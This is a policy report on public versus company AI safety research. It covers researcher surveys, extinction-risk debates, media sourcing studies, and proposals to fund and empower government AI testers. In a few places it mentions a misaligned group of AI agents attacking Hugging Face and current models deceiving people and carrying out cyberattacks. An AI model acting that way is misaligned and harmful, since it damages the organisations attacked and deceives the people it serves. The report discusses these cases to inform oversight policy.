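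Official advice isn't always this open. Governments choose their own advisers and can keep their advice secret or ignore it. An adviser who wants to be invited back also has a reason to avoid unwelcome conclusions.

### Company and university researchers

Researchers also disagree about how fast AI will advance, and their views partly reflect where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI will automate AI research and so accelerate its own development. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

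Twenty of the 25 researchers considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most of those at frontier companies saw a fairly clear path to it. University researchers more often expected major obstacles, such as getting a model to produce original ideas or recognise good ones, and were more sceptical that progress would become explosive.

Company researchers said they were confident because they had seen models overcome one supposed limit after another. They also said their managers encouraged them to discuss the dangers. Some thought academics were out of touch. A doctoral student said that people who raise such ideas at a university risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

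The academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI and a peer-review culture that rewards criticism. Sceptics added that companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join a frontier company, which may explain some of the difference.

The interviews are better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, but only about one in seven took part, and they found ten participants through professional contacts and recommendations. A single author devised the answer categories, and Claude sorted some of the answers into groups.

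METR has since found that AI help accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. This partly supports the company researchers, because it suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. It does not show that the process will become explosive or continue without people.

However, university researchers are not necessarily less worried about AI companies. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 American AI experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Many of the best-known scientists who have warned of extinction, including Bengio and Russell, work at universities.

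### The case against extinction warnings

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied to the pause letter in March 2023. They argued that the harm from AI comes from how people and companies choose to build and use it. A warning about a powerful future machine draws attention away from companies that exploit workers, take other people's data or sell biased products. It can also help those companies, because a company that says it is building something extremely dangerous can present itself as uniquely qualified to manage the danger.

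Critics of extinction warnings also argue that governments should start with harms they can prove. People can document a wrongful arrest or a biased loan decision and hold someone responsible. An extinction warning rests on a chain of predictions that outsiders cannot easily test, because nobody can observe an extinction in advance.

For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. The researchers generally agreed that studies of people produce valuable evidence, but those from technical fields tended to value such studies less. Lack of time, money and access to participants also discouraged this research. If researchers rely mostly on automated tests, they could miss harm that only users would notice.

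Extinction warnings may not distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with over 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk did not make participants less concerned about those harms.

The critics have more support on official priorities. AISI no longer covers bias, and the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition had included. Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to focus on risks from the most capable systems and complement broader work such as the UN panel's. That division of labour is sensible if governments pay attention to both reports, but a government that reads only the safety report will now learn less about harms AI is already causing.

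### When a company scientist sounds the alarm

Scientists at frontier companies may see a danger months before anyone outside, but their companies may gain or lose money from what they say about it. Dario Amodei, a former AI researcher who now runs Anthropic, is the most prominent example. In June 2026 he described the world's policy apparatus as "slow and rickety". Quartz (2026) reported that in the same month his co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research institute, called for a way for AI companies and governments to slow or temporarily pause development together.

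On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and called on the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group might be able to take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

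Amodei thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. He writes that using the models of that period to learn about today's dangers would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He estimates that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

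The Anthropic CEO's proposal is milder than the pause letter because companies would keep training models. They would first let in outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The limits on pace might require the American government to exempt companies from competition law, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026).

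Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics had dismissed earlier warnings as a way to create excitement about AI. Amodei writes that a coordinated plan would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". An agreement among today's leading companies could also make it harder for new competitors to catch up.

These interests do not make Amodei wrong. METR's November assessment supports his claim about faster progress at Anthropic, though his forecast about the internet has no comparable support. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is good evidence that the call had some influence, because he was responding directly to a specific proposal.

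Slowing down, the more demanding part of the plan, still depended on other companies and governments. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The release was consistent with his promise, since he had ruled out a halt, but it means Anthropic had given up little by calling for a slowdown.

Some employees have left their companies so that they can speak more freely. A few days before Amodei's essay, Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Joe Benton, who had left an Anthropic safety team, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped in a race. The sincerity of people who resign is easier to believe because they give up well-paid jobs to say such things. But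 they also lose access to the newest models, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

### Whom the public trusts

In a Pew survey of more than 5,000 American adults, published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, the figures were 55% and 53%.

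Scientists in general are trusted more. In another Pew survey, in October 2024, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists would act in the public's best interests. In a 17-country survey on AI, published in 2023 by researchers at the University of Queensland and KPMG, people had more confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations than in governments or businesses to develop and govern AI in the public interest.

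These surveys all predate the Hugging Face attack and the warnings of 2026, so opinions may have changed. They also don't show whether people who trust scientists also trust a scientist who runs an AI company.

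## Whom the news media quote about AI, and what better coverage could change

Newspaper readers rarely see a scientist's list of employers. They see a name and perhaps the words "AI expert", and they learn that the expert works for an AI company only if the journalist tells them. Some media researchers argue that "sourcing", a journalist's choice of whom to quote or rely on, favours companies in AI news, and that this makes AI look like a private business in which governments have little part. If they are right, news coverage could be one reason public institutions lack money and staff.

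### The first counts

Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate*, published in 2018 by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford. A third of the sources came from industry, most of them chief executives or other senior managers. Another 17% came from universities, and industry sources outnumbered government ones six to one. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements or other company initiatives, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

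Academics who appear in the news may also have ties to companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 follow-up, looked at the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. It counted how often 114 major news outlets had mentioned each one since 1980. Only 49 of the 300 had ties to industry, but they received 65% of the mentions, compared with 18% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 had never appeared in the news.

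The researchers also interviewed British technology journalists, who explained why they return to the same people. Finding a new source takes time, and that person may not say anything usable. Companies have large press offices, and one journalist received at least one email a day mentioning AI. Some reporters admitted reusing quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, so a researcher who appears once is likely to appear again.

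However, these ties may not have caused the publicity. Companies had been hiring prominent academics, often letting them keep their university posts, so some of these researchers may have been famous before they had any ties to industry.

### Has the pattern changed since ChatGPT?

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought a surge of AI news. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of New York Times articles published between January and March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. Only 3.5% of the people mentioned were from civil society organisations.

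Barakat also noticed that the newspaper called some company employees "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Academics and campaigners tended to appear as sceptics, whatever they had said.

These figures come from three months at one newspaper, and Barakat does not give the number of articles. A single running story could have affected them. Musk sued OpenAI at the end of February 2024, for example, and reports on the case would naturally quote people from technology companies.

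A larger German study found more balance. Lüders, Promies and colleagues (2026), in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?*, examined articles about ChatGPT and similar tools in ten newspapers and magazines from November 2022 to the start of April 2024. They used software to find people's names in the articles, then recorded by hand who was speaking and in what role. Of the 1,247 appearances by people who said something about the technology, companies and science each accounted for about 30%, and politics for 12%.

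The balance between industry and science depends partly on how one counts scientists who work in places such as Google DeepMind. When Lüders and colleagues counted them as company representatives, industry's share rose to 34% and science's fell to 26%. They could not confirm that all these scientists were tied to profit-making companies, so the true gap between them may be smaller.

| Study | News coverage | What it counted | Companies | Universities or science | Government or politics |
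|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | Six British outlets, eight months | Sources | 33% | 17% | About 5.5% |
| Barakat | The New York Times, January–March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Not given separately | Not given separately |
| Lüders and colleagues | Ten German titles, November 2022–April 2024 | Appearances by people quoted | 30%, or 34% with company-linked scientists | 30%, or 26% without them | 12% |

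The studies in this table cover different countries and count different things, so they don't show that industry's share doubled after 2018 or that German journalists corrected an earlier bias. An older American study, which Lüders and colleagues cite, found company sources in 65% of newspaper articles on AI. That figure is a share of articles, so it isn't directly comparable with Barakat's 67%, which is a share of people.

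In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) found that business people and scientists were both prominent in Swiss, German, British and American newspaper coverage of AI in the two years before ChatGPT. The balance in Germany may therefore have existed before ChatGPT. The researchers had expected business people to dominate, with scientists well behind. Few articles dealt with AI mainly as an ethical question.

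Company voices are prominent in all of these studies, but they do not always outnumber scientists. Even the newest studies analyse fairly old news, and none covers the reporting on the Hugging Face attack or the disputes over government testing in 2026, when journalists had more reason to call independent evaluators and officials.

### What kind of expert?

Quoting as many scientists as company employees does not guarantee that independent technical knowledge is equally represented. Lüders and colleagues also sorted the speakers with relevant expertise by what they knew. About 41% could build AI tools, and most of these worked for AI or software companies. Another 25% assessed the technology's effects on society, a group that included lawyers, psychologists and novelists. Only 20% explained how the technology works and what its limits are, and nearly all of those were scientists.

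A law professor can explain whether a chatbot company should be liable for bad advice, but may not know whether a new safeguard will stop the chatbot from giving it. If the only technical expert in the article works for the company, the reader has no independent assessment of whether the safeguard will work. The two people who tested the classification sometimes disagreed about a speaker's type of expertise, so the exact percentages are tentative.

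The mix of speakers also changed over time. In early coverage, most were ordinary users such as teachers and students. Developers and people who assess AI's effects became more common in April 2023, just after the pause letter. This increase did not last, and Lüders and colleagues do not claim that the letter caused it.

### From a quotation to a budget

Sourcing could affect public research in four steps:

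1. Journalists rely on company sources, so their articles present AI largely as companies see it.
2. Readers come to think that some problems matter more than others.
3. Voters and legislators demand action on those problems.
4. Governments spend more, or less, on public research.

Some evidence supports the first step. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles on AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Most were cautious and focused on present uses. But articles were more positive when only a product's developers or sellers discussed it. Corvinus University, where one of the researchers works, concluded that journalists need a wider range of sources, including policymakers and critical researchers.

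This is a correlation. A reporter with an hour to cover a product launch may write a positive article and have no time to call anyone else. Adding a critic would probably change the article, but Vicsek and colleagues did not test whether it would.

It is less certain that quoting company sources hides the government's role. Brennen and Nielsen argued that coverage treated AI as a private commercial concern and weakened the case for public action, but they did not measure what readers concluded. A newspaper can quote many business people and still describe a public problem. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that New York Times and Wall Street Journal articles on the ethical problems of generative AI assigned responsibility to society more often than to individuals.

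Decades of research support the second step, though mostly on other subjects. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared the issues in election news with the issues that 100 undecided voters in one American town considered most important. The two rankings almost matched. A 2017 study in *Science* provided stronger evidence. Gary King and colleagues had persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to publish articles on agreed subjects at randomly chosen times. Over the following week, social media posts about those subjects increased by about 63% of a normal day's total. Because the timing was random, the increase can be attributed to the articles.

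Getting people to discuss a subject is easier than changing their opinion of it. Vicsek and colleagues note that readers' education, values and experience all affect how they respond to news. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports that news coverage also differs greatly between countries. Chinese state-aligned media, for instance, present AI with optimism and national pride and hardly mention risks.

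In the third step, influence runs in both directions. Politicians read leading newspapers, but journalists also depend on governments and companies for information. Politico's report on the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI may have helped end the request, but British ministers were lobbying too, so it is hard to tell how much the article contributed.

The best evidence on whether news coverage affects government spending comes from disaster relief. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg reported in 2007 that the United States was less likely to send aid after foreign disasters that happened during the Olympics or other events that filled the news. The Olympics don't change how much help victims need, so the lack of coverage probably reduced the aid.

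Research budgets seem to respond less readily to coverage. News about AI soared after ChatGPT's release, but the publicity was not enough to raise the American testing centre's budget, which stayed flat for three years. Britain set up a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding within months of the release, but its prime minister had also made AI safety a personal priority. None of the sourcing studies examines whether coverage affected a budget, so the claim that quoting more independent sources would lead to more public research is plausible but remains an assumption.

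### Public bodies as missing sources

Reporters may quote few government sources partly because public research lags behind that of companies. When Brennen and Nielsen counted sources in 2018, neither AISI nor its American counterpart existed. A reporter would have struggled to find an official with first-hand knowledge of a new model.

Such officials exist now, but journalists writing about a particular product have less to use because the American centre has paused its public reviews and AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* leaves models unnamed. On release day, a company can offer an interview with the person who built the model.

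Public institutions can increase their share of coverage without waiting for newsrooms to change. They could publish test results for named models around the time those models are released, or let technical staff speak to reporters. This would cost much less than a supercomputer, but ministers and officials would have to accept that staff may say something awkward in public.

### Do company sources simply know more?

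Companies have the strongest claim to be quoted about events inside their own systems. An article on the Hugging Face attack would have been less informative if it had left out OpenAI's staff for balance.

But a company employee is no more qualified than others to judge whether the company has done enough, and has a personal interest in the answer. Science news also doesn't have to rely heavily on industry. Lüders and colleagues note that scientists are usually the largest group of speakers in coverage of subjects such as stem cells, genome sequencing and infectious diseases. Business people become more prominent when a technology could bring large profits or losses, as in the debate over carbon capture and storage.

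An article on a new model could quote an employee on how it works, an independent evaluator on how well the safeguards perform, and an official on what the law requires. The evaluator and the official may know less about the model than the employee does, and a careful reporter would say so.

### Hype and alarm

Academic critics of AI news coverage have more often complained that it is gullible than that it is full of killer robots, a frequent complaint in the technology industry. Nielsen reviewed research up to 2024 in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and judged that news tended to follow industry sources and accept their claims about what AI could do. One review of 30 studies, for example, found that coverage was mostly positive and concerned with economics. Researchers in Canada found few critical voices in coverage there and noted that newspapers treated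 AI more as business news than as science.

Later research suggests that journalists have become more critical, or perhaps were never as uncritical as people assumed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study that found more criticism than expected in American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers between June 2020 and September 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* concludes that established American media had moved beyond their early optimism, with fears ranging from disinformation and lost jobs to human extinction.

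Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher whom Nielsen cites, calls the emphasis on extinction in news coverage an "AI panic" and, like Gebru and Bender, thinks it distracts from present harms. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are evidence against such an effect on the public, but it could still distract governments, which have to choose what to fund. The disaster relief research supports this worry by showing that public money can follow news coverage rather than need. A government that responds only to dramatic stories might pay for tests of cyberattacks and neglect a lending program that treats people unfairly.

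In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tested whether North American news is unusually alarmed about AI. They collected 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. They also took 4,000 articles mainly about other topics from the same outlets. They then used two language models to assess each article's tone and the lesson it conveyed.

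About 33% of North American AI articles were negative, compared with 13 to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles about AI were less often negative than those on other subjects, 41% of which were negative. North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely to convey a lesson about caution, though the difference shrank to five points once Piper and Pearman took account of tone.

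This suggests that much of the alarm comes from a general habit of reporting bad news. It doesn't show whether the warnings were justified, since a negative article can be accurate. The articles also run only to September 2024, well before AI agents attacked real organisations.

Hype and alarm can come from the same sources. The heads of the leading AI companies have themselves warned of catastrophe, so counting company sources no longer shows whether coverage is cheerful. At a Reuters Institute conference in March 2026, Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism projects, said that many "big tech narratives" make AI seem frightening and complicated, which discourages people from asking how it works. Akshat Rathi of Bloomberg said it was a "red flag" that so many articles cited no experts. Both comments appear in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026).

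### What news organisations could do

Specialist reporters could help most with the habit of calling the same few people. The Reuters Institute's 2019 study noted that institutions and prominent sources have more influence when generalists cover science, because generalists find it harder to question what they hear. A specialist is more likely to know which academics have studied a problem and to notice when a company is repeating an old promise. But specialists are expensive, and the industry had already been cutting them. Rathi proposed that reporters who know a subject work with colleagues across the newsroom, as Bloomberg's climate reporters do. A health reporter could then get help with an article on medical chatbots.

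Science media centres offer a cheaper way to reach experts. The first opened in London in 2002, and countries including Germany and Australia now have similar ones. When a story breaks, the centre collects scientists' comments and sends them to reporters, who can quote them or call the scientists for an interview. For AI, a centre could keep a list of university researchers and public evaluators willing to speak at short notice.

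Britain has some experience of what this can achieve. In 2006 the government proposed to ban research on embryos that combine human and animal material. The London centre helped scientists explain the research to journalists, and in 2008 Parliament permitted the research under licence. A parliamentary committee had also opposed the ban, so the outcome was not due to the press campaign alone. The case also shows the risk that a centre will go beyond supplying information and help scientists win an argument. The journalism lecturer Connie St Louis has criticised the centre for making reporters too dependent on its briefings. An AI centre would face a further difficulty because many of its best-qualified experts would have ties to companies.

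Training and fellowships raise the question of who pays. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism funds young reporters to cover AI at established news organisations, and publishes Transformer, a specialist outlet that has reported on the American testing centre. Tarbell has received money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to support a Lenfest Institute fellowship programme that helps local newspapers in the United States use AI.

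A funder concerned about catastrophic risk may attract reporters who share that concern, and a company that provides funding gains goodwill in the newsrooms that cover it, but neither kind of funding proves that a reporter's work is biased. A fair evaluation of a fellowship would compare the fellows with similar reporters who had not taken part on whom they quoted, how many errors they made, and whether they covered a wider range of problems in their articles. Counting the fellows' articles would not measure any of this.

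News organisations also have direct financial interests in AI companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, agreed to license its articles to OpenAI. Researchers who study sourcing examine these two newspapers more than most others. Readers should know about such disputes and contracts when they read about the company involved.

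Nine of the 12 academics with the most news mentions in the Reuters Institute's 2019 study had strong ties to industry. Reporters could ask each expert about consulting fees, shares and research grants, and disclose any ties in a few words, such as "who also works for Google". Disclosure is better than letting readers assume that a professor has no stake in the subject, though it would not make the expert more independent and might lead a reader to wrongly dismiss good evidence.

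Journalists also need to follow up on old announcements. Kao observed that the media publish many promises about AI but seldom check whether companies kept them. Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit, recommended talking to people in low-paid jobs, such as data labellers and content moderators, who may be more willing than senior staff to describe what goes on. Reporters and academics can also work together to fill gaps in what companies disclose.

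*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) emphasises the media's role in exposing the risks of AI systems, but public institutions need the same scrutiny. Much of what outsiders know about the troubles of the American testing centre came from the Associated Press and other news organisations, often through anonymous officials. Reporters could ask how many models a public body tested, how long it had to test each one, and what the company changed as a result. Such reporting may embarrass a government that has promised more than it delivered, but it may also give legislators the evidence they need to justify a larger budget.

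## Proposals for closing the gap

Several members of Congress already want a larger budget for the American testing centre. Other proposals would help public institutions pay specialists more, run larger experiments, demand access to models or resist political pressure. Most proposals would remove only one obstacle, and some depend on others being adopted.

### Money for the American centre

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced H.R. 9363, a bill to write the centre into law. The House science committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what the centre can receive now, but Congress would still have to provide the money in its annual spending laws.

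Obernolte called the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million a year, which is more than AISI's budget, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right amount. FedScoop reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment. The chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want the funding question to endanger the bill.

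The Trump administration has asked for more than the bill would authorise. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requested $16 million on top of an existing $11 million, or $27 million in total. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put the total at $28 million, apparently because they included an adjustment for inflation. The extra money would create 34 posts, and NIST expected the centre to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 instead of four.

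However, the same request would cut funding for NIST, the agency that houses the centre, by 28%, from $1,184 million to $854 million, excluding projects that Congress had specifically directed.

| Source of the figure | Annual amount for the centre | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 spending law | Up to $10 million | Current level |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million | Approved by a House committee in June |
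| Administration's request | $27 million or $28 million | Congress has not settled 2027 spending |
| Obernolte's estimate | About $100 million | Amendment withdrawn |
| OpenAI | "Sufficient funding", with no sum | Policy proposal |

None of these proposals has yet raised the centre's budget. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists committee approval as the last action on H.R. 9363. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) shows that the Senate's 2027 spending bill was still a draft in mid-November. Agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Even when a request succeeds, the money can arrive late. Trump signed the 2026 spending bill on 23 January, almost four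 months into the fiscal year it covered, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

Support for the centre crosses party lines. In an October letter, the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell and the Republican senator Mike Rounds urged the White House to give the centre the budget and expertise to keep up with frontier models. They also asked for more testing at the Energy Department's national laboratories and by qualified private testers (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). A House caucus on AI safety launched in November with 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

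The main objection is that money would not have prevented the centre's worst problems in 2026. A centre with $100 million could still lose its director or have to stop publishing. Passing the bill may also mean accepting limits on state AI laws, because Obernolte is working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a wider draft that would both put the centre into law and override many of those laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If the draft overrode California's SB 53, the public could lose some of the information that companies must now disclose.

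### People

H.R. 9363 would also let the commerce secretary hire up to 15 specialists outside the normal pay rules. The bill's 16 June text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), caps their basic pay at the vice-president's official salary, about $290,000 a year. That is within the range OpenAI advertised for its evaluation job, though OpenAI also offers shares. The best-paid of the 34 posts in NIST's budget request would pay $169,279.

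Fifteen such salaries would cost at most about $4.4 million a year, which is cheap compared with computing. But 15 well-paid experts are too few to cover every frontier company and every kind of risk, and AISI has over 100 technical staff. Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew that amendment too.

Tours of duty, which Kratsios favours, could bring in more people. OpenAI also supports them, and wants the centre to have hiring powers like those Congress gave the government's semiconductor programme. Since 1970, an American law has let universities and many non-profits lend staff to federal agencies. In December 2025 the administration announced a broader scheme, the US Tech Force, to recruit about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, including managers on leave from technology companies.

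These schemes can fill posts quickly, but a tester on leave from a company may have to judge that company's models. The government could bar visitors from work on their former employers and require them to sell their shares. That would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but it would also keep some testers away from the models they understand best, because there are so few frontier companies. S. 3952, a bill before the U.S. Congress, has a section on certifying and auditing temporary fellows.

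### Public computing power

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) has run as a pilot since 2024, using computing time, data and software from federal agencies and companies. The House science committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill to make it permanent. Obernolte, who sponsored that bill too, fears that advanced AI research might otherwise happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies.

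Congress provided $30 million for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) for 2026, far less than originally planned. In 2023 a federal task force estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Researchers who use computing donated by companies depend on firms they may want to criticise. NAIRR serves all of AI research, so more money for it would not necessarily produce more safety research.

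Universities may also have fewer people to use the machines. The White House pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed science in July 2026, but Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027.

Britain's AI Research Resource buys and runs its own computers. The largest, Isambard-AI, cost £225 million and has more than 5,000 advanced chips. Researchers apply to use it for free, so they don't need a company's permission or a grant large enough to rent the same chips. The government plans to expand the resource twentyfold between 2025 and 2030.

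That is an average increase of about 80% a year, while Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold. Public machines therefore cannot close the gap in total computing power, but they can still support valuable experiments on smaller models, including the deliberately deceptive "model organisms" that companies have neglected.

### Public research grants

AISI's Alignment Project funds alignment research outside the institute, which lets it reach researchers who would not take a government job. The project began in July 2025 with £15 million from a group of governments, companies and charities, and offered computing time and grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to £27 million and the first 60 projects had received awards.

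Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder, arguing that its technical staff should focus on work that only AISI can do. Choosing and supervising grants does take experts' time, but AISI can leave the administration to Britain's research councils and use its staff only to define the problems and judge the best applications. The companies' contributions are more awkward because, although they increase the fund, researchers who hope for another grant may avoid subjects that would embarrass a donor.

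The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives individual programme directors unusual freedom to choose projects and stop those that fail. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aims to develop AI systems that come with mathematical evidence that they will stay within set limits. The IAPS researchers found only two company papers on systems that are safe by design, so the programme puts public money into a subject that companies have neglected. The approach may never work for a general-purpose model. ARIA is also exempt from Britain's freedom of information law, which saves time but makes its decisions harder to examine.

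### An invitation or a legal right

AISI and the American centre see unreleased models only when companies invite them to, and a company can stop inviting them. A legal right of access would let officials formally demand to see a model and penalise a company that refused.

H.R. 9363 would continue to rely on voluntary agreements with companies and would give the centre no power to regulate. Officials would need a company's consent to publish information it gave them, and no government body could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies might share more under these terms, but a public tester that found a serious danger could do little beyond warning the company and the White House.

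OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models undergo the centre's evaluation before public release, once the centre has enough staff and equipment. The centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty, so the evaluation requirement would depend on adequate funding.

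The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* describes Altman's campaign in Washington for more testing money and against mandatory government approval. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* treats the lack of a power to block models as the central question about OpenAI's plan. OpenAI's defenders could reply that a small agency might block a useful model by mistake or delay it because of a backlog.

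Another objection is that mandatory rules could make it harder for smaller companies to compete. OpenAI has called for such rules at the national level, including common testing and independent assessment. The Next Web's commentary *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that a large company already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller one would have to build a department to comply. A law could reduce this problem by covering only the most capable models, as OpenAI proposes for the evaluations.

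### The European Union's powers

The European Union has gone furthest in creating a legal right. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them, through its AI Office, on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

The office can demand documents from a company. It can test a model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the company is obeying the law, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint outside experts to run the tests and request technical access, including to source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the office to a danger. The Commission can then require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

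A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's 2026 revenue were twice its first-half revenue, 3% would be almost $1 billion.

The office has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how readily it will use them. To add to its expertise, it invited bids in 2025 for about €9 million of outside help in assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

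The Act has gaps besides the grey zone that covered the Hugging Face attack. Companies do not need the office's approval to release a model, and they can keep a model out of Europe. The American government may also object. It has told its own testing centre to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation.

### A legal footing for AISI

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said legislation would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations and make AISI an independent public body. Two years later, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that AISI still had no legal power to compel access.

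Drafting such a law would cost little, though enforcing it would require more staff. It would protect AISI if a company decided to stop cooperating, but would offer less protection against a request like Washington's in September 2026. Company engineers might also speak less freely to an institute that could penalise them. The British government could partly avoid this by giving a separate regulator the power to compel companies and leaving the technical work to AISI.

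### Protecting a public tester's independence

A fixed term would make it harder for a government to replace a director whose findings it disliked. H.R. 9363 requires the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months but sets no term. But fixed terms do not always protect officials. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics partway through a four-year term, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

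The public still saw those figures because the bureau publishes them on a set schedule. A duty to publish can keep information public even when the official who produced it loses their job. The June text of H.R. 9363 allows the director of the testing centre to publish an evaluation but does not require it. A stronger law could require a public summary for each named model within, say, 30 days of its release, with dangerous details in a secret annex.

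A duty to publish would cost almost nothing, but companies that share models voluntarily might share less if they expected bad publicity. The duty would therefore work best alongside a legal right of access. It could also help outside researchers, because NIST plans to follow new rules against using federal grant money to publish results unless a statute requires publication or an agency approves it in advance.

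The bill contains one useful publication duty, which would give the centre 180 days to define publicly which models count as "covered frontier systems". Trump's June order instead bases the threshold on a classified test.

#### Levies on companies

A levy would make companies pay for public testing without letting them choose the tester. A 0.25% charge on Anthropic's compute spending, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $100 million a year, roughly what Obernolte thinks the centre needs. Congress could exempt smaller developers. H.R. 9363 does not include a levy.

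American drug companies have paid fees towards the review of new medicines since 1992. The fees let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and approval times fell. Critics say the arrangement gives the industry too much influence, because the agency negotiates its performance targets with companies every five years. A levy on companies to fund AI testing would be less open to this influence if the law fixed the formula for calculating it and companies had no part in setting the testing body's goals.

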